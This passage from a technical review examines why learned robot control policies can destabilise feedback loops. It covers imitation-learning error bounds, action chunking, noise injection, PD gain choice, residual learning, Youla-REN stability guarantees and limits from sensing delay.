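$$\min\!\big(1.05^{H}\epsilon_n,\ 1/(ML^2)\big),$$

where $L$ limits the policy's slope and $M$ its curvature. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

In this theorem, a simple policy reacts only to the current state. Its average output varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness in its output has the same distribution in every state. The learning method may use the demonstrations in any way, but it has no access to the plant's equations and can't try out commands. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it proves that such plants exist but not that a typical robot arm is one of them.

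### Two plants with identical demonstrations

The proof centers on two plants, each with two states $y$ and $z$ and two commands $u$ and $v$. For one choice of the construction's parameter, the plants are as follows.

| | Next $y$ | Next $z$ | Expert's $u$ | Expert's $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 | $1.4y + 0.6z + u$ | $-0.6y + 0.2z + v$ | $-1.4y - 0.6z$ | $0.6y$ |
| Plant 2 | $-0.9y + 0.6z + u$ | $0.2z + v$ | $0.9y - 0.6z$ | $0$ |

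Both plants are stable without any command, and each expert keeps its own plant stable. Every demonstration starts with $y = 0$. Both experts then command $u = -0.6z$ and $v = 0$, so $y$ stays at zero and $z$ shrinks to a fifth of its value at each step. The recordings from the two plants are identical and don't show how either expert would respond to a nonzero $y$.

The imitator still has to choose that response. Suppose it commands $u = ay - 0.6z$. Each step then multiplies $y$ by $1.4 + a$ on plant 1 and by $-0.9 + a$ on plant 2. Plant 1 is stable only if $a$ lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and plant 2 only if $a$ lies between −0.1 and 1.9. No value of $a$ satisfies both conditions, and the best compromise, $a = -0.25$, makes $|y|$ grow by 15% per step on either plant.

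A policy can destabilise a plant that is stable when left alone. Plant 1 is stable because a positive $y$ lowers $z$, which in turn lowers $y$. The expert's command $-0.6z$ cancels half of $z$'s effect on $y$, and the expert compensates by also commanding $-1.4y$. An imitator that has seen only the $-0.6z$ term copies it without the $-1.4y$ term, and $y$ grows by 40% per step.

To make $y$ nonzero in the full proof, Simchowitz and colleagues add an opening step in which the policy has to imitate a complicated function, and its unavoidable error gives $y$ a small initial value. In their simulations of the construction, ordinary imitation performed worse on the plant as training went on, although its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Random commands caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy, because the plant's stability stopped those errors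 from accumulating.

The problem is worse if the plant is unstable without the expert. Another theorem describes a family of such plants on which the error can double at every step. This holds for every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, even if its policies have memory or use randomness.

### Executing several commands per observation

Zhang and colleagues respond to this result with two practices that many roboticists already use. One is action chunking, in which the policy reads the state once, outputs a sequence of commands, and executes them before reading it again.

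Suppose the faulty policy $u = 0.2x$ for the one-state plant plans ahead using a poor learned model of the plant, $x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t) + u(t)$. The policy is stable on this model because each step multiplies the state by $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$. Its planned commands are therefore $0.2x$, $0.7(0.2x)$, $0.7^2(0.2x)$, and so on. On the real plant, a chunk of $\ell$ commands multiplies the offset by $2\times 0.9^{\ell} - 0.7^{\ell}$.

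| Commands per chunk | Offset multiplied by, per chunk | Offset after 50 steps, from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.0013 |
| 25 | 0.14 | 0.0002 |

The policy and its model are equally wrong in every row. Within a chunk, the planned commands fade and the plant's own stability shrinks the real offset. At each new observation, the policy reacts to the offset again and enlarges it. With chunks of six or more commands, the plant has enough time between observations to shrink the offset by more than the policy enlarges it.

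This is why less feedback from the learned policy can make a robot more robust. The PD loop keeps measuring and correcting the joints throughout the chunk. Only the learned feedback pauses, and it may have the wrong sign in states absent from the demonstrations. The drawback is a slower response to anything the PD loop doesn't measure. For example, if somebody moves the cup during a chunk, the arm will still reach for the cup's old position.

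The theorem for chunking has four conditions:

- The plant beneath the policy has the stability property.
- The expert's and the learned policy's outputs have a limited slope.
- The policy plans its chunks as if it were acting on some model on which it is stable, though that model need not resemble the real plant.
- The chunk is longer than a threshold of the form $\log(\text{const})/\log(1/\rho)$, where the constant depends on $C$ and the slope limit.

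The squared deviation from the expert, summed over the whole task, is then at most a constant times the policy's squared error on the expert's states, and the constant does not depend on the task's length. The threshold depends strongly on how quickly disturbances die out in the plant, and increasing $\rho$ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it about tenfold. The condition on the internal model is the most doubtful in practice, because ordinary training doesn't enforce it. Zhang and colleagues list this condition among their limitations.

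In one experiment, policies learned to hang a tool with a simulated arm, a difficult task in the robomimic benchmark, from 100 demonstrations by a trained expert policy. Executing slightly longer chunks of commands greatly improved the success rate. Predicting longer sequences but executing only the first command had much less effect, as the theorem implies. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with no stable loop beneath the policy, chunking made performance far worse.

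### Noise in the demonstrations

For plants that are unstable without the expert, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead. In some demonstrations, they add random noise to the expert's command before it reaches the plant, but record the command the expert intended. In the two plants above, the noise would push $y$ off zero, and the recordings would then contain the expert's response, $-1.4y$ on one plant and $0.9y$ on the other. Ordinary training can infer the expert's slopes from these responses, whereas TaSIL, the training method mentioned earlier, requires the slopes as data.

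The guarantee requires that the plant be stable under the expert's control, that the plant, the expert and the learned policy all respond smoothly, and that the noise level $\sigma$ stay below a limit set by that smoothness. With half of the demonstrations noisy, the total squared deviation over $T$ steps is at most a constant times

$$\frac{T}{\sigma^{2}}\,J_{\text{demo}} ,$$

where $J_{\text{demo}}$ is the policy's squared error on the mixed demonstrations. The bound grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of exponentially. It also favours larger noise, up to the limit, since halving $\sigma$ quadruples it. Some clean demonstrations are necessary because noise shifts the average path of a nonlinear plant, and a policy trained only on noisy runs can inherit that shift.

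On HalfCheetah, noise injection did about as well as DAgger and DART, two older methods that collect new data from the expert after each round of training. Recording the noisy commands instead of the intended ones led to very poor performance at the highest noise level. The smoothness assumption is restrictive for robot arms, because forces change abruptly when a gripper touches something.

### Is the system beneath the policy really stable?

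In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested whether the system absorbs errors at individual states in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At each state, Goyal added an error about as large as the policy's typical error to one command, replayed the remaining commands unchanged, and measured how fast the resulting deviation grew or shrank, usually over 24 steps.

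A low-level tracking loop rarely stops a learned policy's errors from growing. In most states the deviation neither clearly grew nor clearly shrank, and in the rest it grew more often than it shrank. The median growth rates for the robomimic demonstrations were modest, at 0.009 per step for picking up a can and 0.017 for fitting a square nut, or 24% and 50% over 24 steps. The rates were highest for the tool-hanging task, where Zhang and colleagues found chunking very helpful, so stability in their sense can't fully explain chunking's success.

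Goyal also let the policy observe and replan at every step after the error. This rarely made a growing error clearly shrink, so the learned feedback seldom corrected errors either. Goyal concludes that engineers should explicitly train policies to recover from deviations, because standard imitation doesn't reliably teach them to.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) offers a different explanation. Later commands in a chunk depend on an older observation, which contains less accumulated drift and is therefore closer to the training data. This helps only if the policy can predict the expert's current action from an old observation, and the experiments suggest it can. The one-state example also fits this explanation. If the faulty policy observes at every step, but with a delay of nine steps, and uses its poor model to predict the current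 state, the observation's weight in the command falls from 0.2 to 0.008, and the offset dies away without any chunks. Under either explanation, the policy benefits from reacting less to its own drift.

In tasks that involve contact with objects, a robot can track its targets better and still fail. Sato, Konosu and colleagues (2024), in *Error-Feedback Model for Output Correction in Bilateral Control-Based Imitation Learning*, trained a network to write the letter A with a robot arm, then gave it the recorded motions for two characters it hadn't been trained on, 4 and B. They fed the difference between the desired and predicted next states back into the network's input. In a network without memory, this feedback improved both the joint angles and the drawing for the 4, which resembles an A. For the B, the angle errors fell significantly but the drawing did not improve, probably because the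 pen didn't touch the board. The second stroke of the B lay outside the range of motion in the training data.

### What policies do when the scene changes

Chunking relies on nothing important happening between observations. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests policies with mid-task disturbances, which lowered the average success rate across 17 policies by 26.5 percentage points. For five of the policies, the experimenters also froze the camera images just before the disturbance, for about an eighth of the task. In another test, they replaced the policy's commands after the disturbance with those recorded in an undisturbed run. The table gives success rates for $\pi_{0.5}$, a widely used model that turns images and instructions into robot commands. Without disturbances, it succeeded 93.3% of the time.

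| Disturbance | Live images | Frozen images | Recorded commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object moved | 50.4% | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| Transported object dropped | 65.3% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| Obstacle placed in the path | 21.1% | 41.3% | 16.9% |
| Camera moved | 16.3% | 38.8% | 98.8% |
| Camera signal lost | 65.8% | 83.8% | 99.4% |

The policy needed new images when an object had moved, and recorded commands were useless. Recorded commands succeeded almost every time when only the camera had moved, while the policy failed because it reacted to the shifted image. The obstacle is the most worrying case, because the policy did better without fresh images even though they contained the information it needed. Three of the other four policies also did better with frozen images when an obstacle appeared.

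*LIBERO-Pro2.0* summarises these tests by comparing the benefit of live rather than frozen images with and without a disturbance. The benefit was smaller under disturbance for all five policies, by 4.1 to 19.8 points on average. The largest reduction, for OpenVLA-OFT, is partly an artefact. Freezing the images roughly halved its success even in undisturbed runs, and after some disturbances its success with live images was already so low that freezing could hardly reduce it further.

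Taking new observations more often did not consistently improve success. Averaged over five kinds of disturbance, the success rate was 21.6% when the policies executed whole action chunks, 24.1% when they took a new observation halfway through each chunk, and 19.2% when they took one after an eighth of the chunk. The best interval differed between policies. This agrees with Goyal's finding that replanning seldom corrects an error.

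The experimenters also tried three ways of recovering. Continuing with recorded commands lowered success by 17 to 41 points on average, for the reason shown in the table. Returning the robot to its pose before the disturbance made little difference for four of the five policies. Pausing raised success by 19 to 28 points for the same four and lowered it by 16 for OpenVLA-OFT. With an obstacle in the path, pausing raised $\pi_{0.5}$ from 21.1% to 91.3%, almost its undisturbed rate. The gains from pausing are suspiciously large, and may have come from the disturbance passing during the pause, so that the policy never had to deal with it.

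Training on disturbances worked better than any of these. Fine-tuning on 800 disturbed and 800 ordinary demonstrations raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate on held-out tasks under five types of change from 47.9% to 70.1%. The rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with obstacles, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with changed camera positions. The benchmark does not test changes in mass, friction, stiffness or damping, which a fixed loop corrects best.

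### Choosing the gains of the tracking loop

The one-state plant suggests that a stiffer PD loop can make a policy's errors grow faster. The plant is equivalent to a loop that closes a tenth of the gap to its target at each step, $x(t+1) = 0.9\,x(t) + 0.1\,r(t)$. The faulty policy then corresponds to a target of $r = 2x$, twice as far from zero as the state, which multiplies the offset by 1.1 per step. A stiffer loop that closes 80% of the gap would multiply it by 0.2 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 per step, because it follows the wrong target more closely.

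Bronars and colleagues found the same tendency in imitation learning. They converted the same motions into position targets for different gains, so that only the targets differed, and trained policies on them. Across six simulated tasks, soft and heavily damped loops gave significantly higher success rates than other gain settings did.

These policies were also worse at predicting the expert's targets. A softer loop needs targets further from the actual angle, which are harder to learn. With $K_p = 10$, the target that holds the elbow level is about 17° above level, compared with 4° at $K_p = 40$. But a softer loop also turns the same target error into less torque error. An error of 0.05 radians causes a torque error of 2 newton-metres at a gain of 40 and 20 newton-metres at a gain of 400. When Bronars and colleagues added comparable noise to the targets, the soft loops kept the arm close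 to its path, while the stiff ones failed completely. Soft loops also did better on a real arm, with 100 new demonstrations collected at each of four extreme gain settings. In a separate study with 12 people and 1,297 trials, soft loops did not make it harder to collect demonstrations by remote control.

Policies trained by trial and error were less sensitive to the loop's settings. On seven simulated tasks, Bronars and colleagues found a successful policy at all four extremes of stiffness and damping after retuning the other training settings. These policies are trained on the states that their own mistakes lead to, which probably lets them learn to compensate for the loop.

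However, comparisons of gains in simulation can be misleading. In *ImpedanceMimic* (2026), a method for imitating recorded motions, the policy sets the joint gains as well as the targets. A version with fixed gains scored 65.6% when the simulator computed the PD torques in the simplest way. With two more stable ways of computing them, it scored 89.1% and 84.4%, against 91.6% and 91.4% for learned gains. Most of the fixed gains' initial shortfall therefore came from how the simulator computed the torques. Damping mattered more than stiffness for the quality of the motion. Holding damping within 10% of its nominal value made the torques six times as jerky.

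A policy that reacts too much can also cause problems when it moves from simulation to a real machine. On a real arm that had to reach for targets, Bronars and colleagues found the largest departures from simulation with stiff, heavily damped loops, even though their simulator reproduced the response of those loops more than ten times as accurately as that of the others. The usual failure was rapid oscillation. The PD loop was stable under smooth commands, and the arm shook only when the policy chose the targets. Varying the simulated dynamics by 10% during training did not eliminate the oscillation. Over all gain settings, the share of runs that ended in oscillation fell from 21.8% when the policy set 100 targets a second to 5.0% when it set 10. With more time between targets, the joints could settle, so the policy had fewer unfamiliar transients to react to.

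## Can the learned part be built so that it cannot destabilise the loop?

In the experiments on joint gains, each PD loop was stable, but the arm could still shake because the learned policy closed a second loop around it. Engineers can reduce this risk by tuning the PD loop, or by restricting how large the learned part's commands may be, how strongly it may react, or which signals it receives. With the right restrictions on the learned part, the loop is stable whatever weights training produces.

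### Adding a learned command to a conventional one

Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, add a learned command to the command of a conventional controller:

$$u = \pi_H(s_m) + \pi_\theta(s_m, s_o),$$

where $s_m$ is the state of the robot and $s_o$ the state of the objects around it. The conventional part $\pi_H$ moves the arm along its path. The learned part $\pi_\theta$, which they train by trial and error, deals with contact and friction.

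In the main test, a real arm had to lower a block into the gap between two standing blocks without knocking them over. When the standing blocks were aligned, the conventional controller succeeded in all 20 attempts, with or without the learned command. When they could start tilted by 20° either way, it succeeded alone in 2 of 20 attempts and with the learned command in 15 of 20. Training took about three hours and included the tilts, so these results don't show how the learned command behaves outside its training data.

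Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, developed the same idea independently and tested it in simulation. One of their conventional policies pushes a block to a target, but when they lowered the block's friction coefficient from 1.0 to 0.18, the policy pushed the block off the table. The learned correction fixed this after a million simulator steps. They set the network's last layer to zero so that the combined policy starts as an exact copy of the conventional one, but this protects a good controller only until training changes the weights.

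Neither method guarantees stability. Johannink and colleagues point out that the conventional controller can make the robot's tracking error decay exponentially if one neglects the learned command. A plant with one state shows why that condition matters:

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u(t) + w(t), \qquad u(t) = -0.7\,x(t) + v(t).$$

Here $w$ is an outside disturbance and $v$ is the learned command. Without $v$, the conventional feedback halves the state at every step. If the network outputs $v = 0.6x$, the state grows by 10% per step. The proof for the conventional controller is still correct, but it applies only to the loop without $v$.

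The simplest remedy is to cap the learned command. As with a capped change to the reference, the plant then stays within a fixed distance of the path it would have followed without the learned part, even if the network takes the state as input. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any contracting loop. In the example, a cap of 0.1 limits the distance to 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

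The cap does not make the state return to zero. With $v = 0.6x$ capped at 0.1, a state that starts slightly above zero drifts up to 0.2 and stays there, and one that starts slightly below drifts to −0.2. An error of that size may be harmless for a drone in open air but ruinous for a block in a narrow gap. The calculation also holds only if the motor can deliver both commands together. If the motor's limit is 1, the combined command can exceed it once the state is beyond about 1.3.

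### A limit on how strongly the learned part reacts

Limiting the learned part's gain, instead of its size, can make the effect of a disturbance die away completely. Let $z$ be the signal that the learned part reads, and let $g$ be its gain, so that its output is at most $g$ times as large as its input. (The size of a signal here means the square root of its summed squares over the whole run.) The plant turns the learned command back into part of $z$. Suppose that it returns at most 0.4 of the command's size, and that outside disturbances contribute $d$:

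$$\|v\| \le g\,\|z\|, \qquad \|z\| \le 0.4\,\|v\| + \|d\|.$$

Substituting the second inequality into the first and collecting the terms in $v$ gives

$$\|v\| \le \frac{g}{1-0.4g}\,\|d\| ,$$

provided that $0.4g$ is below 1. The learned part's gain must therefore stay below 2.5. This is the small-gain condition in its general form: the product of the gains around the loop must be less than 1. The conditions $k > L$ for the scalar error bound and $L_1L_4 < 1$ for the reference-altering network are special cases.

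A gain just below the limit keeps the loop stable but may be useless. The learned command can be at most 1.7 times as large as the disturbance at $g = 1$, but 10 times as large at $g = 2$ and 60 times as large at $g = 2.4$.

As with the reference-altering network, the condition rules out helpful reactions along with harmful ones. In the one-state example, a constant $v$ of 1 eventually moves the state by 2, so a network that reads the state must have a gain below 0.5. This excludes slopes above 0.5, which can destabilise the loop, but also slopes between −1.5 and −0.5, which keep it stable. To allow the learned part a higher gain, the designer has to find a signal $z$ that the learned command affects less.

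### Reading only what the model failed to predict

One such signal is the difference between the measured state and a model's prediction. Youla and Kučera worked out the theory for linear plants in the 1970s, and Barbara and colleagues extend it to nonlinear plants with neural networks. In the one-state example, the controller goes through four operations at every step:

1. It predicts the current state from the previous state and command: $\hat x(t) = 1.2\,x(t-1) + u(t-1)$.
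2. It measures the actual state and computes the prediction error $z(t) = x(t) - \hat x(t)$.
3. The learned part, usually written $Q$, turns the present and past prediction errors into a command $v(t)$.
4. The motor receives the sum $-0.7\,x(t) + v(t)$.

If the model is exact, the prediction error is the previous disturbance, $z(t) = w(t-1)$. The learned command moves the plant, but the model predicts that movement, so it cancels out of $z$ and $Q$'s output cannot affect its own input. The learned part and the conventional loop therefore form a chain instead of a new loop, and a chain of stable systems is stable.

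Suppose a single push moves the state from 0 to 1. The conventional loop alone brings it back through 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Adding $v = -0.5z$ returns the state to zero in one step. If bad training data had produced $v = -3z$ instead, the state would jump to −2.5 before decaying, so control would be poor but the loop would still be stable. The guarantee covers every stable $Q$, whatever its training data, but it doesn't ensure that the learned part improves control.

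Barbara and colleagues prove that this structure can represent every controller that makes the loop contracting and smooth, provided that the model is exact, the sensors measure the whole state, and the conventional loop is already contracting and smooth.

Now suppose that the motor is 24% stronger than the model assumes. The prediction misses 24% of every command, so

$$z(t) = 0.24\,u(t-1) + w(t-1),$$

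and $u$ contains the learned command. The loop has reappeared. After accounting for the conventional feedback, the largest share of $v$ that returns in $z$ is about 0.4, for commands that change sign at every step. The small-gain limit is therefore about 2.5. The gain of −0.5 remains stable, but with −3 the state now swings from side to side and grows by 14% per step. The weights that were merely bad with an exact model have become dangerous.

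If the motor may be up to 24% weaker or stronger than modelled, the small-gain limit is still much higher for a network that reads the prediction error (2.5) than for one that reads the state directly (about 0.44).

The designer has to choose in advance how much mismatch to allow for. At 50% mismatch, the limit falls from 2.5 to about 1.0, so a network designed for 24% may no longer be safe. If the motor loses more than 71% of its strength, the conventional loop is unstable and the guarantee does not apply. An exact model is also a demanding assumption for the plants that led engineers to use learning.

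On many machines, sensors measure only part of the state, so an observer has to estimate the rest. An observer is a model that runs alongside the plant and corrects itself from the measurements. For nonlinear plants with unknown disturbances, relying on an observer weakens the guarantee even if its model is exact. Barbara and colleagues construct an example in which two runs with the same constant disturbance but different starting points never converge. Both runs stay bounded, and in general the trajectories stay in a tube whose width is proportional to the disturbance.

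Furieri (2026), in *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback*, places a weaker requirement on the conventional part, which only has to be a linear feedback that stabilises the plant's linear approximation near the target. Engineers can usually design one. With any suitable learned dynamics, the target is then exponentially stable, but only for starting points close enough to it, and the theorem doesn't specify how close. For example, the loop $\dot x = -x + 100x^3$ is exponentially stable at zero, but a state that starts more than 0.1 from zero diverges. Furieri suggests estimating the safe region with separate methods. The theorem also requires the plant's exact equations.

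### Networks that stay stable during training

The Youla construction needs a learned part that is stable for any weights. Ordinary recurrent networks can be unstable for some weights, and checking the weights after every update would be slow. The alternative is to produce the weights with a formula that always gives a stable network.

A single memory cell shows the trick. Furieri sets the decay rate of each cell to

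$$\lambda = -\varepsilon - \log(1+e^{\mu}),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant and training adjusts $\mu$. The logarithm is positive for every $\mu$, so $\lambda$ is always negative and the memory always fades. A similar formula can fix the gain. In discrete time, the cell

$$q(t+1) = a\,q(t) + (1-|a|)\,z(t), \qquad v(t) = \gamma\,q(t)$$

has a gain of at most $\gamma$ for every $a$ between −1 and 1.

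Recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) do this for a whole network. A REN combines a linear memory $q$ with a layer of hidden units $h$:

$$\begin{aligned} q(t+1) &= Aq + B_1h + B_2z + b_q,\\ h &= \sigma(C_1q + D_{11}h + D_{12}z + b_h),\\ v &= C_2q + D_{21}h + D_{22}z + b_v . \end{aligned}$$

The function $\sigma$ has a slope between 0 and 1. Training adjusts a list of unrestricted numbers, which a fixed formula converts into the network's matrices. Whatever the numbers are, the resulting network is contracting and, if the designer wants, has a chosen Lipschitz constant. Ordinary gradient methods therefore work without extra constraints.

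The hidden units appear on both sides of the second equation, so the controller has to solve that equation at every time step, which can be slow for large networks. If $D_{11}$ has non-zero entries only below its diagonal, the controller can compute the units one after another in a fixed time.

### Youla-REN and the cart-pole

Barbara and colleagues use the name Youla-REN for a Youla controller whose learned part is a REN. All their tests were simulations. In one, the reward depended only on keeping the commands small, so an unrestricted policy that maximised it would send zero commands and leave the loop unstable. The Youla-REN reduced the commands but kept the loop stable.

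Another test used a linear plant whose best controller is very close to instability. It compared the Youla-REN with a residual version, in which the same type of network read the measurements instead of the prediction errors. After training on 100-second runs, the residual policies seemed to stabilise the plant, but longer runs showed that they did not. A slow instability may be barely visible in a short training run. The Youla-REN performed well in the long runs at every stage of training.

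In the third test, a cart had to balance a 10-metre pole whose mass could be anything from 0.14 to 0.35 kg, while the conventional controller assumed 0.2 kg. Barbara and colleagues used the small-gain condition to set the REN's gain limit. They also trained a residual policy that used an ordinary recurrent network with no gain limit.

That policy worked well over most of the range but became unstable with light poles when runs lasted longer than those in training. Training had included masses from the whole range, so the policy failed on plants within its training range. The Youla-REN was stable for every mass, and its cost came close to that of the best fixed linear controller for each known mass. Its guarantee applies only to this range of masses and to the linearised cart-pole, not to a pole that has fallen far from vertical.

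They then removed one component at a time, keeping the stability guarantee in each case:

| Version | Network reads | Gain limit of the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Youla-REN | Filtered prediction error | 1.7 | Near-optimal |
| Linear network | Filtered prediction error | 1.7 | Much higher cost |
| No filter | Prediction error | 120 | Higher cost |
| Residual | Filtered measurements | 0.15 | Far worse |

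The limits in the table are not directly comparable, because the filter also changes the size of the signal. With the filter, the full version's gain can be only about 0.04 for very slow signals but can reach the thousands for the fastest. Without the filter, a single limit of 120 applies at every frequency. The residual version had a lower limit and a filter 20 times weaker, so its total gain was about 230 times lower than the full version's at every frequency. The guarantee left this network too little gain to do anything useful. How much a gain limit restricts a network therefore depends on the signal the network reads.

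### A flight controller with a "universal" guarantee

*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (Pries and Ryll, 2025) applies the construction to a quadrotor. A conventional controller computes the acceleration needed to follow the reference path, and a REN adds a correction. The REN's inputs are the difference between the measured state and a model's prediction of it, and the upcoming part of the reference path.

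Pries and Ryll claim "universal stability guarantees" in their abstract, but their proof covers a much narrower case. It assumes an exact model, sensors that measure the whole state, bounded disturbances that do not depend on the state, and a conventional loop that is contracting. They acknowledge that model error creates a feedback loop through the network, which could destabilise the drone unless the network's Lipschitz constant is small enough, but they do not calculate how small it must be.

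The drone in their simulations violates several of these assumptions. Air drag depends on the drone's velocity, and the controller's model leaves drag out. The rotors have limited thrust, so the conventional loop cannot contract for every state and reference. The drone crashed in some of the tests under that loop even without the network.

The table compares three controllers on 30 trajectories that the unmodified drone could follow. It gives the average position error in flights without a crash, followed by the number of crashes, which was calculated from the published rates.

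| Change | Conventional | Predictive | Conventional with REN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass 30% lower | 0.71 m, 1 crash | 0.73 m, 1 crash | 0.59 m, none |
| Mass 30% higher | 0.89 m, 2 crashes | 0.78 m, 3 crashes | 0.62 m, none |
| Drag 50% higher | 0.74 m, 2 crashes | 0.73 m, none | 0.67 m, none |
| Motor lag 30% longer | 0.49 m, none | 0.42 m, none | 0.44 m, none |
| Outside force of 15 N | 0.65 m, 2 crashes | 0.71 m, 8 crashes | 0.34 m, 1 crash |

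The REN made the conventional controller more accurate in every row and reduced crashes from seven to one. It helped most against the outside force, which is about twice the drone's weight. Training had included random forces of up to 20 N, so this disturbance was familiar. The REN also reduced the error by 9% to 30% under changes in mass, drag or motor lag, which training had not included. These are good results on an unfamiliar plant, but the theorem doesn't explain them, and the one crash shows that the guarantee did not apply in every case.

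The REN also helped on three paths that demanded more thrust than the rotors could produce. It reduced the error on a vertical loop from 5.47 metres to 1.19, and by at least 40% on the other two paths. The predictive controller was still more accurate on two of the three, but it took about 3 milliseconds per command, five times as long as the controller with the REN. Pries and Ryll flew a real quadrotor along a racing path in strong wind, where their controller stayed closer to the path than the other two controllers did.

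### The prediction error without the guarantee

The prediction error can be useful to a policy even without a limit on the policy's gain. *Neural Internal Model Control* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the prediction error to an ordinary policy as an extra input and trains the policy by trial and error on randomised dynamics. An L1 compensator also computes a prediction error, but uses it to cancel the disturbance by a fixed rule.

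Their model treats the robot as a single rigid body. It predicts the next position, orientation and velocities from the current ones and the commanded accelerations, so it needs no model of the legs, the motors or the ground. The policy also reads the robot's state, which closes an ordinary feedback loop, and the policy's gain has no limit. There is no stability theorem for this design, and the Youla argument would not prove that it is stable.

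In simulation, quadrotors followed zigzag paths with corners too sharp for any drone to track exactly. The test ranges for mass, size and motor constants extended beyond the training ranges. The maximum mass, for example, was 0.95 kg in training and 1.14 kg in testing. The table gives the tracking errors in metres when random outside forces acted on the quadrotors.

| Policy | Training ranges | Wider ranges |
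|---|---|---|
| No disturbance signal | 0.154 | 0.367 |
| With an L1 estimate of the force | 0.138 | 0.559 |
| With the true force | 0.084 | 0.189 |
| With the prediction error | 0.064 | 0.132 |

The policy with the prediction error was the most accurate in both columns, but its error doubled in the wider ranges. Those ranges contain the training ranges, so the average includes familiar drones and probably understates the error on unfamiliar ones. Gao, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did little tuning of the competing methods. But poor tuning of an estimator can't explain why the policy that received the true force also did worse. The likely reason is that the force alone doesn't reflect a changed motor or arm length, whereas the prediction error reflects any mismatch.

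A more detailed model made little difference in calm conditions. With outside forces and the wider ranges, it reduced the error from 0.119 to 0.105 metres in a smaller set of runs. Noise in the model's inputs had a larger effect, raising that error to 0.231 metres at the highest level tested. On a simulated four-legged robot climbing stairs, adding the prediction error to a standard policy reduced the error in walking speed from 0.200 to 0.101 metres per second.

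They also flew a real quadrotor, which weighed about 1 kg, with loads of 200 and 330 grams hanging from a rope. Tracking remained fairly stable with both loads. When they removed the prediction error from the policy's inputs, the drone struggled to hold its height with the heavier load. If the policy was trained on the same ranges as in simulation, even the unloaded drone was slightly heavier than any drone in training.

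### Checking a finished network, and bounding its performance

Engineers can also leave the network's structure free and verify the result. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) does this for a simulated pendulum whose motor may be up to 25% weaker or stronger than modelled. A verification program searches for a set of starting states from which the loop is provably stable for every motor strength in this range. With the initial network, the area of this set was 6.0, measured in radians times radians per second. Training the network together with the certificate enlarged it to 8.1.

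This method gives the size of the safe region, which Furieri's theorem does not, and it doesn't require the network to take a special form. But the certificate covers only one set of weights, so engineers have to verify the network again whenever they retrain it, whereas a Youla-REN keeps its guarantee through any amount of retraining.

Stability doesn't limit how large the tracking error may be. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, bound performance instead, for the case where the disturbances in use differ from those in training. Their method produces a distribution of controllers, from which the engineer draws one at random. With high probability over the training data, the expected loss in use is at most

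$$\text{average training loss} + L\rho + \text{a term for limited data}.$$

$L$ is the average rate at which the loss can grow with the disturbance. $\rho$ is the average distance between the new disturbances and the old ones when the two sets are matched as closely as possible. If $L$ is 2 and $\rho$ is 0.3, the shift adds at most 0.6 to the expected loss. A controller that reacts less to disturbances has a smaller $L$, so the shift can add less to its expected loss.

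The engineer has to supply $\rho$ without having seen the new disturbances. The practical version of the method also needs a known linear plant and runs of fixed length. It covers stronger or differently timed gusts, but not a heavier drone.

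## What can no feedback loop correct?

Even if a learned part cannot destabilise the loop, it may leave errors that the loop cannot remove. Corrections can arrive too late, need more force than the motor can produce, or push in the wrong direction. If the sensor or the target is wrong, the loop may measure no error. Raising the gain doesn't solve these problems and often makes them worse, so engineers have to change the hardware, the motion or the training data.

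### Corrections that arrive late

Suppose a controller pushes a state $x$ back towards zero with gain $k$, but acts on a measurement that is $\tau$ seconds old. A lasting model error $d$ pushes the state away:

$$\dot x(t) = -k\,x(t-\tau) + d .$$

*Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) shows that the loop is stable exactly when $k\tau$ lies between 0 and $\pi/2$. At the upper limit, the state oscillates with a period of $4\tau$. Each correction then arrives a quarter of a cycle late, so on average it neither damps the oscillation nor adds to it. At higher gains, the oscillation grows.

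With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the gain must stay below 15.7. The state settles where $kx = d$, so a model error of 2 leaves a tracking error of at least 0.13. In practice the error is larger, because oscillations near the limit take a long time to die out. According to *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020), the state always oscillates once $k\tau$ exceeds $1/e$. Staying below that value limits the gain to 3.7 and leaves an error of 0.54.

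An integral term would remove this constant error, but no controller can react to a change before its sensor detects it. If $d$ jumps from 0 to 2, the state moves by 0.2 before the first correction.

Delay also limits how steep a model error the loop can withstand. Suppose the plant has an unmodelled term $ax$ that pushes the state $x$ away from zero. Without delay, any proportional gain above $a$ stabilizes the loop. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and $a = 6$, the gain must lie between 6 and about 12. At the same delay, no proportional gain works once $a$ reaches 10.

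Halving the delay doubles the highest usable gain. If a camera is slow, engineers can add a fast inner loop that uses the joint sensors, though it corrects only what those sensors measure. Slower motion also helps, because the plant's state changes less during the delay. A Smith predictor runs a model of the plant without the delay and feeds back the model's output, which permits higher gains. It needs an accurate model, so it is least reliable after the plant's dynamics have changed. Non-minimum-phase plants, which can first respond in the wrong direction, limit the gain in a similar way even when measurements are instant.

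### Errors that move to other frequencies

Feedback multiplies errors by the sensitivity function $S$, and Bode's sensitivity integral fixes the total of its logarithm over all frequencies:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi\sum_i \operatorname{Re}p_i .$$

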